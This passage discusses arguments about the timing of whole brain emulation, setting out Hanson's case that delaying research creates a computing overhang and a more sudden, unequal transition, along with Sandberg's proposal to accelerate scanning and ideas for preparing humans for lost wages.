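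Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the transition more sudden and less equal. It would be more sudden because computers would keep improving during the delay, creating an overhang. A government that stopped emulation research for 20 years would move from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. The transition would also be less equal, because the first few clans could fill most jobs before anyone had scanned other candidates, and human workers would have less time between the first signs of falling wages and the loss of their incomes.

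The argument applies to a research ban that doesn't restrict computing. A government could avoid the overhang by slowing chip production as well, but Sandberg asked who would want to do that. He suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience instead, so that emulations arrive while they are still expensive to run. That would reduce the danger of a sudden change, but it would also start the competition sooner and leave less time to negotiate the treaties Shulman wanted. Delay would help most if people used it to prepare, for example by spreading asset ownership widely enough that humans could live without wages.
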